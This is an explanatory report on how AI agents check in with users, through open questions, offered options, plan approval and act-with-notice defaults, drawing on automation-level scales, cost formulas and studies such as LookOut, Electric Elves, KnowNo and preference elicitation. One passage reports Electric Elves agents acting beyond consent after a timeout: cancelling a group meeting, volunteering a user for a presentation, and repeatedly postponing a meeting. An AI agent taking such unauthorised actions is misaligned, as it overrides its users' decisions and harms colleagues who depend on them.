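# How an AI agent should check in with its user: open questions, offered options, plan approval and acting with notice

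## Four ways an agent can consult its user

An AI agent is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as searching the web, editing files, sending messages and spending money. People give it instructions in ordinary language, and these are often underspecified, meaning they leave out something the agent needs to know to do what the user wants. For example, "book dinner with the Chens on Friday" doesn't include the place, time or budget. The agent can fill some of the gaps from the user's calendar or past bookings. For the rest, it either guesses without telling the user or checks in. A check-in is any point at which an agent involves its user before, during or just after acting, and it can take four basic forms.

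### The four forms

With an open question, the agent asks for the information it is missing and the user answers in their own words. For example, the agent might write, "Where would you like to eat, at what time, and roughly how much do you want to spend?"

With offered options, the agent does some of that work first and gives the user a short list to pick from, such as "Thai near the Chens' house at 7:00, about $30 a head, or Italian on Mill Street at 7:30, about $60?" A yes/no question ("Do you want the same place as last time?") is the shortest version of this list. If the list ends with a box for "something else", a user who likes none of the options still has to answer an open question.

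In plan approval, the agent describes what it will do and waits until the user accepts, edits or rejects the plan. For example, it might say, "I will book a table for four at the Italian place on Mill Street for 7:30 on Friday, about $60 a head, and then text the Chens the address. Shall I go ahead?" A permission prompt, such as "Allow a $40 deposit?", is similar but covers only one action. It has the form of a yes/no question, but the agent is asking whether it may take a step it has already chosen, rather than what the user wants.

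The last form is the act-with-notice default. The agent states what it will do or has assumed, and proceeds unless the user objects. It comes in three variants, which differ in when the notice arrives and what the user can still do about it:

- Notice before the action. "At six this evening I'll book Mill Street for 7:30 on Friday, unless you tell me not to." The hours until six are the veto window, the time between the notice and the action during which an objection stops the action.
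- Notice after the action, with a chance to undo it. "I've booked Mill Street for 7:30 on Friday. You can cancel free of charge until noon on Thursday."
- An assumption stated in the finished answer. The agent hands over a draft invitation to the Chens, and a line underneath reads, "I assumed 7:30 and about $60 a head." There is nothing to cancel. A user who disagrees asks for a new draft. This variant fits reports and computer code better than bookings, because nobody else has acted on a draft yet.

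Three features tell the forms apart: who produces the content, whether the work stops until the user replies, and what silence means.

| Form | Who produces the content | Does work stop for a reply? | What silence means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | The user | Yes | No answer, so no booking |
| Offered options | The agent writes the list, the user picks | Yes | No choice, so no booking |
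| Plan approval | The agent, with edits by the user | Yes | No |
| Act-with-notice default | The agent | No, or only for the veto window | Go ahead, or let it stand |

The last column shows most clearly how plan approval differs from the act-with-notice default, since the two can look alike on screen. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), a survey of data-exploration software in which person and program both take the initiative, describes a program that sorts documents into topics. The program proposes to merge or split a group of documents, gives the user some time to accept or decline, and makes the change if the user clicks "accept", so this is approval with a deadline. The coding agents Jules and Devin, by contrast, can show a plan that counts as approved once a timer runs out. The user sees something similar in both cases, a proposal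 and a limited time to answer it, but by the silence test the timed plan is an act-with-notice default.

Silence is also poor evidence of agreement, because a user who approves of a notice and a user who hasn't seen it may both send no reply. Pilots offer a partial parallel. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000), a review of human-factors research for the US Air Force, reports that as automation took over direct control of aircraft, wrong control actions became rarer and failures to step in when needed became more common. Olson explains this partly by noting that people are relatively poor monitors and often miss critical events. Fatigue should matter less for an agent's user, who gets an occasional message rather than watching instruments for hours. But the user may be away from the screen when a message arrives, whereas the pilot is at least in the cockpit.

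### An older scale of automation

Engineers were classifying arrangements like these long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms and proposed ten levels of automation. These range from level 1, where the human gets no help, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and acts alone. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

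Three of the levels are directly relevant to agents. Their usual wording comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who restated the levels in 2000. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints their version in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). At level 5 the computer makes a suggestion and "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7 it "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human".

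Plan approval and permission prompts sit at level 5, and notice with a veto window sits at level 6. The other two variants of acting with notice both fall at level 7, although only one has an undo button, because the scale doesn't account for undoing. Offered options belong lower down, where the computer lists alternatives and the human chooses among them. Open questions have no level because the scale ranks who picks and carries out an action once the goal is clear, and "where would you like to eat?" is a question about the goal. At levels 8 and 9, the computer informs the human only on request or at its own discretion. An agent that guesses and doesn't tell the user belongs at these levels and is no longer checking in.

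According to Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Sheridan and Verplank derived their levels by assigning each of five functions ("gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells") to the human or the computer, rather than by ranking whole systems. The three features in the table work in a similar way. "Selects" roughly corresponds to who produces the content, while "approves" and "starts" together determine whether the work stops. None of the five functions covers the effect of silence, although this is the main difference between levels 5 and 6.

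The scale has drawn steady criticism as a guide to design. Shneiderman objects to its single dimension, on which more automation means less human control, and argues that a system can have plenty of both. The dinner agent, for example, could compare forty restaurants, check two families' calendars and then present a plan in which the user can change every line. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and ask why their field remains committed to a model "of questionable predictive value". Sheridan replies to part of this criticism in his book, saying that the 1978 report was never meant to guide design. The levels are therefore best used as names. A veto window of ten seconds and one of ten hours are both level 6, but users shouldn't be expected to catch the same mistakes in each.

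Aviation researchers use two broader terms. Under management by consent, automation acts only after the operator agrees. The Airbus A320 required this for a programmed descent from cruising altitude, which its computer would not start until the pilot took an enabling action. Under management by exception, automation acts unless the operator intervenes, as when a flight computer flies the whole programmed route and the pilot steps in only to change it. Level 5 is management by consent, and levels 6 and 7 are management by exception. Under management by exception, the operator has to decide when to step in. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, calls this a dilemma and examines it through proposals to turn air traffic controllers into managers of exceptions.

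The same split has newer names. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, a "human-in-the-loop" application cannot complete any task without human operation or confirmation, while a "human-on-the-loop" application can normally finish without intervention. *Human intervention and review*, a help page from the vendor Magical for a company's agents, describes "supervised autonomy", in which the agent acts at once and a person reviews the logged decisions within a set period. The page recommends this where mistakes are recoverable, and suggests asking whether catching one within 24 hours would be soon enough. In this report's terms, that is notice after the action, and the advice depends on whether the action can really be undone. It
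 would suit booking a restaurant table, which can be cancelled on Thursday, but not texting the Chens, because a text can't be unsent.

### Burden, residual error and satisfaction

A designer can compare the four forms by burden, residual error and satisfaction. Burden is the time, attention and mental effort a check-in takes from the user, including the interruption itself, reading the message, deciding what to say and typing the reply. Residual error is the share of tasks still done wrong after the check-in. Satisfaction is how users rate the experience, or which form they pick when they have the choice.

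Residual error has two sources. One is how often the agent proposes something wrong in the first place. The other is the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals or actions that the user notices and stops. If *p* is the first and *c* the second, and if every mistake the user catches gets put right, then

residual error = *p* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose 20 percent of an agent's plans are wrong and its user catches 60 percent of those. Then 8 percent of the tasks still go wrong. An open question mainly reduces the share of plans that are wrong, because the agent learns what the user wants before it commits to anything. Plan approval and acting with notice don't change that share, so they rely on the user to catch the wrong plans. Offering options partly reduces wrong plans and partly relies on the user to catch them, with the added risk that the user picks an option when none is right.

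A form of consultation can do well on burden and badly on error. A formula can combine the two by weighing a minute of the user's time against a spoiled dinner, but it needs separate figures for each. With plan approval, for example, accepting a plan on a phone takes three seconds, and the user may not notice in that time that the agent picked the branch of the restaurant on the far side of town. Kaber and Endsley call someone who watches another controller's actions and accepts or rejects them a "passive information processor". They worry that someone who only reviews loses track of the process and then performs badly when they need to step in.

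Kaber and Endsley's own experiment shows how far a ranking can depend on what the researcher counts. Thirty university students played a simulation in which they had to eliminate boxes of different colours and sizes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. The experiment compared ten ways of dividing the work between player and computer. Players eliminated the most boxes when they devised the strategy alone and the computer helped carry it out, and fewer when player and computer devised strategies together. Whether the player or the computer then selected the strategy made no significant difference. However, fewer boxes slipped through as the level of automation went up, and the most slipped through when players did everything by hand. A fast game with a fixed goal is very different from an underspecified request, so the useful finding is that two reasonable measures disagreed,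 and the particular ranking should not be carried over to agents.

Informing a user also doesn't ensure that the user notices. Olson describes the crash of an A320 on its approach to Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew meant to enter a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same input set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway. Olson writes that such errors often stem from mode indications that fail to capture the pilots' attention. A user can similarly miss an assumption stated in the last line of a long answer.

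Satisfaction with an agent can even make users less likely to catch its errors. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) reports a survey of 273 pilots at one major airline and places their cockpit automation at the act-then-inform level. In their comments on coping with the automation, pilots most often described being extra vigilant because they doubted its reliability. One described treating it "like a bad copilot" whenever it was changing modes. By the same reasoning, a smooth, agreeable agent should get less scrutiny. Kaber and Endsley link highly reliable automation to overtrust and slower detection of failures. However, Bhana's pilots were describing their own habits, and nobody measured whether the suspicious ones caught more errors.

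Less scrutiny can be reasonable when an agent becomes more accurate. If an agent's plans are wrong 20 percent of the time and the user catches 60 percent of the errors, the residual error rate is 8 percent. If a better agent is wrong only 5 percent of the time and the user relaxes until the catch rate drops to 20 percent, residual error falls to 4 percent and the user does less work. But if the agent is still wrong 20 percent of the time and has only become more pleasant, the same drop in scrutiny raises residual error from 8 percent to 16. Satisfaction might well rise in both cases, so a satisfaction score cannot be used alone to tell them apart.

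Each kind of evidence covers only part of this subject. Theory can show which form has the smallest expected loss for given error rates and penalties. Experiments with people can show that a form caused a difference, though usually on tasks the researcher made up. Tests with simulated users, where a language model or script answers the agent's questions, can cover thousands of tasks with known right answers, but a script doesn't reproduce human boredom or annoyance. Records of real use show what people did, and surveys show what they say they like. Sheridan, in *Automation*, warned his colleagues to keep these two apart.

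## Theory: when each form should cost the user least

We can add burden and residual error together if we measure both in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. A spoiled dinner then counts as the number of minutes the user would have given up to prevent it. For any set of error rates, we can compare the totals to find which form should have the lowest, and at what point a different form would.

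### One cost formula for all four forms

Let *a* be the attention that a check-in takes, in minutes. The agent works from some reading of the request, which includes the user's answer if it asked a question, and *w* is the chance that this reading is wrong. If the reading is right, the user pays nothing more. If it is wrong, the user catches the error with probability *d*, the catch rate, and spends *k* minutes correcting it. Otherwise the error goes through and the user suffers a loss *L*. The expected cost is therefore

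*a* + *w*[*d*·*k* + (1 − *d*)·*L*].

The residual error of the previous section is *w*(1 − *d*), with *w* and *d* in place of *p* and *c*.

The meaning of *w* depends on the form. After an open question, *w* is the chance that the agent misunderstands the answer. With offered options, it is the chance that the list leaves out the right interpretation, and *d* is then the chance that the user points this out instead of picking the closest option. With plan approval and with notice, *w* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong.

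The figures below for the dinner with the Chens are invented. They are in minutes and assume that a correction takes one minute (*k* = 1).

| Form | *a* | *w* | *d* | Cost if *L* = 10 | Cost if *L* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | 2 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Offered options | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Plan approval | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 13.8 |
| Notice | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 20.4 |

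For notice, for example, the sum at *L* = 10 is 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10) = 2.4.

Offered options take the least of the user's time here because half a minute of attention removes most of the agent's uncertainty. Plan approval takes the most at *L* = 10, because reading a plan takes 1.3 minutes longer than reading a notice and the better catch rate saves only about 0.7 minutes. Plan approval takes less time than acting with notice once a missed error loses the user more than about 17 minutes, but with these figures both take much more time than open questions and offered options, where the agent first finds out what the user wants.

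### When the ranking changes

Suppose the agent has booked this dinner many times and its best guess is wrong only 5 percent of the time, while a short list leaves out the right reading only 1 percent of the time. At *L* = 10, the total is 0.48 minutes for notice and 0.56 for options, so notice is better. If the booking carries a large deposit and *L* is 100, the total is 2.7 minutes for notice and 1.0 for options, so options are better again. The two are equal at *L* = 14.

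In general, a list is worth its extra attention when the drop in *w*, multiplied by the average time lost to an error, exceeds that extra attention. Here the list takes 0.3 minutes more than the notice and lowers *w* by 0.04. At *L* = 10, an error loses the user 5.5 minutes on average, so the list saves only 0.22 minutes, less than the extra 0.3 it takes. At *L* = 100, the average loss is 50.5 minutes and the list saves about two minutes, so it is worth using.

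Open questions take the least user time when the agent can't write a good list. If the list misses the right reading half the time (*w* = 0.5), options take 3.3 minutes at *L* = 10, against 2.2 for the open question. Notice and plan approval do no better, because they rely on a single guess, which can't be right more often than the whole list. With the table's figures, the open question becomes faster than options once the list misses the right reading more than about 30 percent of the time. An agent could easily miss more often than that with a new user or a request like "plan something nice for my mother".

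The errors considered so far are misread wishes, but an agent can also understand the request and carry it out badly, for example by texting the address to the Chens' old phone number. A question about the user's wishes won't reveal this kind of error, because the user doesn't know what the agent is about to do, but a plan that lists the steps might. Suppose that 10 percent of jobs contain such an error of method, and that a plan catches 70 percent of errors of either kind. At *L* = 100, the user then loses an average of 13.0 minutes per job with options alone, ten of them to errors of method. With options followed by a plan, the user loses 6.6 minutes, including two minutes on the check-ins instead of half a minute. At *L* = 10, adding the plan isn't worthwhile, because it raises the total from 1.8 minutes to 2.6.

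### What silence tells the agent

Suppose the agent sends a notice and no objection comes back. Either the reading was right, which has probability 1 − *w*, or it was wrong and the user didn't catch it, which has probability *w*(1 − *d*). The chance that the reading is right is the first case as a share of both:

P(right | no objection) = (1 − *w*) / [(1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *d*)].

If a guess has a 0.6 chance of being right and users catch half of wrong notices, silence raises that chance to 0.75. If they catch only a tenth, silence raises it to 0.625, so it is almost no evidence that the guess was right. Even a user who isn't negligent can have a catch rate of 0.1, for example by opening one notice in five before the veto window closes and spotting half of the errors in those.

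The same formula covers approval, with a click on "accept" in place of silence. If the user reads plans closely enough to catch 70 percent of the wrong ones, a click raises the agent's confidence that the plan is right from 0.6 to 0.83. If the user barely reads them and catches only 10 percent, a click raises it to 0.625, the same as silence after a notice that hardly anyone reads, though the click also shows that someone was at the screen.

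An agent can be fairly sure that the user would agree and still lack permission to act. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, separates belief from permission in its formal model. When a user accepts, rejects or ignores a message, the agent updates its belief about what the user wants. A separate ledger records what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a revocation can alter it. Silence can therefore raise the agent's confidence that the user would agree from 0.6 to 0.75, but it can't authorise a payment. An act-with-notice default would need permission in advance, such as a standing instruction to book anything under $100 unless the user objects.

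### Horvitz's thresholds for doing nothing, asking and acting

Designers were making this kind of calculation well before language-model agents existed. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked out when a program should do nothing, ask the user or act. His example was LookOut, an addition to Microsoft Outlook that read each email the user opened and tried to help schedule any meeting the email mentioned. A text classifier, initially trained on about 500 emails that called for using the calendar and 500 that didn't, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help.

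The calculation starts from four outcomes: the user wants the help or doesn't, and the program acts or doesn't. Each gets a utility between 0 and 1. Acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that the user wants help exceeds a threshold

*p\** = harm / (harm + benefit),

where harm is the utility lost by acting when the user didn't want it, and benefit is the utility gained by acting when the user did. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unwanted calendar window scores 0.2 and leaving the user alone would have scored 1, so the harm is 0.8. If a wanted window scores 1 and its absence 0.4, the benefit is 0.6, and the threshold is 0.57.

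Horvitz then adds asking as a third choice. A needless question usually annoys the user less than a needless action, and asking before a wanted action is usually a little worse than just taking it. If a question scores 0.8 whether or not the user wants the action, the single threshold becomes two. The program should do nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75.

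The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window does more harm to a user who is deep in other work. If that lowers the window's score from 0.2 to 0, the threshold for acting rises from 0.75 to 0.8. Going without help does more harm to a user in a hurry, so LookOut should step in at a lower probability.

LookOut asked yes/no questions and treated silence as a no. If the user didn't reply, the program made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want help. Acting was also fairly harmless, because LookOut filled in an appointment that the user could edit before saving. If it couldn't determine the day from the email, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Because *L* was so small, it was reasonable to act on a moderate probability, but it would be reckless to use the same thresholds for an agent that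 sends the invitations itself.

Tang and colleagues extend the choice to four modes: staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means offering a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. The agent also decides how to word a question and which channel to send it through as part of the same choice. Staying silent has value because the agent may learn more by waiting. Horvitz's thresholds are a special case of this model, which holds for a single decision among candidates with a fixed order.

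### What an answer is worth

Horvitz's calculation has one line for "ask", whatever the question. To choose between questions, an agent needs to know what decision theorists call the value of information for each one: the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. In the dinner example, booking on a guess without checking loses the user 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes on average. A list that contains the right reading 95 percent of the time cuts this loss to 0.5 minutes, so it saves 3.5 minutes, or 3 after subtracting the half minute the user spends on it. A fully reliable answer to an open question saves all 4 minutes but takes 2 to give, for a net saving of 2. An answer that wouldn't change the booking has no value, even if the agent learns a lot about the user from it.

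People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) propose that people ask when their expected regret is high, meaning how much they expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. In their first experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. When the list of drinks was long, participants asked a question back more often if they didn't know what kind of drink the customer preferred. When the list was short, they tended to recite all of it, since that took little effort and was sure to include any suitable drink.

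A second experiment, with 120 participants, varied how serious a mistake would be, from opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to ask from 0 to 100. Ratings were about 20 points higher with some uncertainty than with none, but further uncertainty didn't raise them, and a more serious mistake raised them by only about 4.5 points. In the formula, *L* multiplies the whole risk, so an agent that copied these participants would probably give too little weight to the stakes. The experiment also studied the people who ask, while an agent's user has to answer.

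Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure for language-model agents:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It drafts a few questions, and for each one it estimates how likely each possible answer is.
3. For each possible answer, it revises the probabilities and works out how good its best action would then be.
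4. It averages over the answers, subtracts the value of acting now, and subtracts a fixed cost per question.
5. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

They argued against the common practice of asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, because a threshold doesn't account for the stakes and the right setting changes with the task and the cost of a question. To show this, they mixed an animal guessing game, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with a medical diagnosis task, where it earned 10. At the same cost per question, their agent kept asking about the patient for several rounds after the threshold method had stopped. Across 20 combinations of task, model and cost, their procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18. It did worse when the cost per question was high. In one series with Gemini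 2.5 Flash at the highest cost, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0.

Dong and colleagues allow only yes/no and multiple-choice questions, to keep step 2 manageable. Every check-in in their experiments therefore offers options, so their results can't show when an open question would have been better.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. Its method, REVOIR, keeps a handful of possible intentions in plain language, writes free-form questions and simulates the user's reply under each intention. It also accounts for the possibility that the user may correct the agent after it acts, which earlier methods for deciding when to ask mostly ignored. An agent may therefore learn as much from a wrong first attempt as from a question.

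In the dinner example, acting on a guess without corrections loses the user 4 minutes on average, counting the guesses that turn out right, so a two-minute open question is worthwhile. If users catch 90 percent of errors and fix each in a minute, that average falls to 0.76 minutes, and the question takes more time than it could save. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested methods on ambiguous factual questions and let a simulated user correct wrong answers. REVOIR was the only method that consulted the user less overall as a result. But their simulated user is meant to correct every answer that misses the point, so *d* is close to 1 by design. With real users who miss errors, the agent would overestimate the benefit of acting first.

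In a second test, on household tasks such as cooking an omelette to someone's taste, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the simulated user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about 6 points, so the extra questions didn't improve accuracy. But REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly for setting up a better one.

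Both procedures calculate while the user waits. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, instead trained the judgement into a small model. They hid some of the details in descriptions of images and rewrote the rest as ordinary requests. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description, answered only what was asked and might stop answering. The model was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. In a study with 76 people, the trained model produced images that matched the target better than the untrained model's did, with fewer questions and in less time. The training limits how many questions the user will answer rather than penalizing each one, which may be closer to how people behave. It doesn't teach the model that getting some hidden details wrong would be much worse than getting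 others wrong.

### Electric Elves: ask, wait, then act

The calculations so far assume that the user replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) deals with users who don't. It describes Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a personal agent called Friday. About ten people used the system heavily in the second half of 2000. Friday's hardest job was deciding whether its user would make it to a meeting on time and, if not, telling the other attendees or moving the meeting.

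The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, then waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in the meeting room while it waited for someone who was away from their desk to reply. The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday asked, waited five minutes and then decided for itself. This strategy starts as a question, but by the silence test it ends as an act-with-notice default. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its five minutes ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

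The researchers then worked out what the time limit should depend on. Let *U* be the quality of the user's decision and *A* the quality of the agent's. *W*(*t*) is the cost of having waited until time *t*, *f*(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the chance that no reply has come by time *T*. If the agent asks, waits until *T* and then acts, the expected utility is

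∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*)·[*U* − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*)·[*A* − *W*(*T*)].

The first part covers replies that arrive in time and the second covers the agent's own decision. The agent should take the decision back as soon as the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds *U* − *A*, the advantage of hearing from the user. So an agent should sometimes wait indefinitely. If waiting costs build up at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely in every minute, this comparison stays the same over time, and an agent that was right to wait at first is right to keep waiting.

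This also explains why five minutes was a poor limit to set for everyone. Users took an average of five minutes to answer a message on a workstation and an hour on a handheld device. If a reply is equally likely in every minute, as the researchers assumed, 63 percent of workstation users would answer within the limit, but only 8 percent of handheld users would. For the rest, the agent would act on its own judgement, which is fine if that judgement is about as good as the user's but disastrous if it is ten times worse.

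The later version could also gain time to wait for an answer, for instance by moving a meeting back 15 minutes. Delays inconvenience the other attendees, so the agent had to plan ahead and choose one long delay over many short ones. For a small meeting with the user in their office, Scerri and colleagues calculated an expected utility of 14.8 if the agent decided alone, −277 if it asked and waited indefinitely, and 41.9 if it asked and then decided. For a large meeting with the user out of the building, asking first gave no higher expected utility than deciding alone.

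In the months after the change, the agents repeated none of their earlier serious mistakes, while usually deciding half or more of the meeting delays on their own. People adapted to the agents, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday declared them late.

Electric Elves also shows that the wait for an answer matters. The cost formula counts the user's attention but not this wait, so a higher *L* always strengthens the case for asking. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping co-workers waiting, their agent at first asked more and then asked less, because a slow reply had become too risky. Restaurant tables go to other people while the agent waits, so on a busy Friday it could be better to book a table with free cancellation and notify the user than to ask even a very good question first.

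### KnowNo: listing every option that might be right

For offered options, the number that matters most is how often the right reading is missing from the list. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, found a way to put a ceiling on it. Their system, KnowNo, plans for a robot that receives instructions like "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. It works as follows:

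1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. The system drops every option whose probability is below a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose among them.

The cut-off comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collect, say, 400 example situations, mark the right option in each and record the probability that the model gave it. For a target of 85 percent, they set the cut-off so that the right option meets it in 341 of the 400 examples, then tighten this requirement slightly to allow for an unlucky set of examples. If new situations resemble the old ones, the right option will meet the cut-off at least 85 percent of the time, even if the model's probabilities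 are poor, because the cut-off is based on how the model did on the examples.

KnowNo's guarantee covers errors, but meeting it with a poorer model takes more of the user's attention, because the robot has to ask for help more often. In kitchen tasks with a target success rate of 85 percent, it asked for help 67 percent of the time with the model PaLM 2. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of content, it still met the target but asked 86 percent of the time. In a longer job, where a robot arm sorted toy food to match someone's preferences, the target was 75 percent. The robot completed 74 percent of the jobs, against 38 percent without help, and it asked at least once in 92 percent of them.

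KnowNo's cut-off also does not depend on *L*. If the probabilities are the same, the robot treats choosing the wrong snack and putting a metal bowl in a microwave alike. Dong and colleagues list KnowNo among the methods that neglect stakes. A designer can require 99 percent coverage for risky jobs, but somebody must first identify which jobs are risky. The robot also acts without notice when only one option passes the cut-off, so the user has no chance to object if the robot is confident but wrong.

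### Where the assumptions give way

Each of these calculations needs a chance of error, a loss and a catch rate, and agents can get all three wrong.

An overconfident agent will choose notice too often. If it puts its chance of error at 5 percent when the real chance is 40 percent, it sends a notice and expects the user to lose 0.48 minutes. The user actually loses 2.4 minutes on average, when a list would have taken 0.8. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate in the animal game and less accurate in medical diagnosis, where the stakes were ten times higher. KnowNo avoids this problem only if somebody has labelled a few hundred examples from the same setting. Labelling took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks, but few users will do it for their own calendar and inbox.

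The loss is harder to estimate because it is known mainly to the user. In the experiments, the researchers assign it. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the utilities or the thresholds, and REVOIR takes its costs from the word limits the user sets on questions and answers. Scerri and colleagues doubted that a typical user could write down such numbers and offered fixed rules instead, such as that Friday must never move a meeting to lunchtime. This seems more practical. A rough figure for *L* is good enough for most dinners, since an error of a few minutes barely changes the total, and an outright ban can cover the cases where a wrong figure would do serious harm.

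The least safe assumption is that the catch rate stays the same however often the agent checks in. Dong and colleagues treat the tenth question as no more of a burden than the first, which they acknowledge is a simplification. KnowNo's guarantee requires a person who answers faithfully every time, even in the run of jobs where it asks in nine out of ten. Experiments on approving plans and single actions have measured how much users catch, but the formula already shows why they might stop reading carefully. Suppose a user skims each plan in six seconds (*a* = 0.1) and catches 30 percent of errors instead of 70. At *L* = 10, the total is 3.0 minutes per plan, the same as with careful reading. The time saved on reading is lost to spoiled dinners, so the user has no reason to change. If the habit carries over to a booking where *L* is 100, the total rises from 13.8 minutes to 28.2. An agent that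 weighs each check-in separately will therefore ask for approval too often, because it ignores how each routine request makes the user read the next one less carefully.

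## Experiments comparing open questions with offered options

The table in the previous section is based on the assumptions that an open question takes two minutes of the user's attention, that a short list takes half a minute, and that both leave the agent fairly sure of what the user wants. Experiments with people can test such assumptions, but only a few compare the two forms directly. One experiment also suggests that people check an assistant's work less carefully after answering its questions, a drawback that the formula leaves out.

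### What a model learns in five minutes

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared several ways for a model to find out what a person wants. Each of their 388 participants worked in one of three areas: which online articles they would like to read, when (if ever) it is right to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. People differ on all three, so the model couldn't know their answers beforehand. Most participants spent up to five minutes on one of these four methods:

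- Open questions (81 people). GPT-4 asked, for example, what hobbies the participant enjoyed and why.
- Yes/no questions (80 people). GPT-4 asked, for example, whether the participant enjoyed articles about health and wellness.
- Generated examples (80 people). GPT-4 made up an article, a situation or an email address, and the participant judged it.
- Self-written prompts (86 people). The participant wrote a short paragraph about their preferences, without any questions.

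The other 61 participants labelled real news articles as interesting or not, which is an older way to train a recommendation system.

Participants then judged a fixed set of test cases (16 articles, 28 situations involving stolen bread or 54 email addresses). GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated the probability that that person would say yes to each case. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a yes at 0.8, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

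Li and colleagues wanted to reward speed as well as accuracy, so they plotted how far the average score had risen after each minute and measured the area under the curve. For example, if one method gains 10 points in the first minute and nothing afterwards, while another gains 2 points in each of the five minutes, both end 10 points up, but the area is 45 for the first method and 25 for the second.

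On this measure, all three kinds of question improved GPT-4's predictions in all three areas, compared with having no information about the person. The gains were statistically significant for articles and stolen bread, but for email addresses only the gain from generated examples was significant. Open questions beat self-written prompts on articles and email addresses, and roughly matched them on stolen bread. Yes/no questions beat self-written prompts in all three areas, though the difference on stolen bread could have been chance.

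Participants also rated how mentally demanding their method was, from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a prompt, especially when the questions were yes/no or asked them to judge an example. This supports the assumption that offered options burden users less than open questions. It gives less support to the idea that offered options lead to poorer results, since yes/no questions also did well.

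Two features of the design limit what the study shows about open questions and options. Li and colleagues tested each kind of question against the methods without model-written questions, but didn't test open questions against yes/no questions. Participants who got yes/no questions could also type whatever they liked. One replied that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read political articles. A yes/no button would not have captured both parts of that answer. The study therefore compares question wording more than reply format.

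The self-written prompts did badly because people thought they had explained themselves better than they had, which matters to any agent working from a user's first request. Participants who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. In the email area, self-written prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. An agent that took the first statement as a rule would have rejected an address its user considered fine.

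All of these results come from a version of GPT-4 released in June 2023, which both asked the questions and made the predictions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) added several checks in a revised version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. After the full five minutes, the question-based methods were still generally ahead, but their lead was often no longer significant. So questions seem to help most in the first minutes, and further questions may not be worthwhile. The open model Mixtral asked questions and made predictions about as well as GPT-4. When GPT-4o made the predictions from the old transcripts, open questions were still significantly better than the older methods for articles but did worse for email addresses. GPT-4o took people's stray answers too literally. When a participant said that an address didn't need a dot after the @ sign, GPT-4o concluded that they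 would reject an ordinary address that had one.

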